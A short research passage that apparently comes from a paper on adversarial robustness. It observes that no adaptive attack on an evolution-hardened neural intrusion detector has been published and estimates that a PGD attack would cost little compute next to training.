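No one appears to have published an adaptive attack on a neural intrusion detector hardened by evolutionary search. Dong and colleagues include no evolved intrusion detector among the defences they review in their October 2026 survey. An adaptive attack would take little compute for anyone who has the trained network. The PGD attack on 1,000 flows would need 10,000 gradient computations, about one twenty-thousandth of the 200 million needed to train 2,000 candidates. Most of the effort would go into designing attacks for the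 particular defence and checking that the altered traffic still works.
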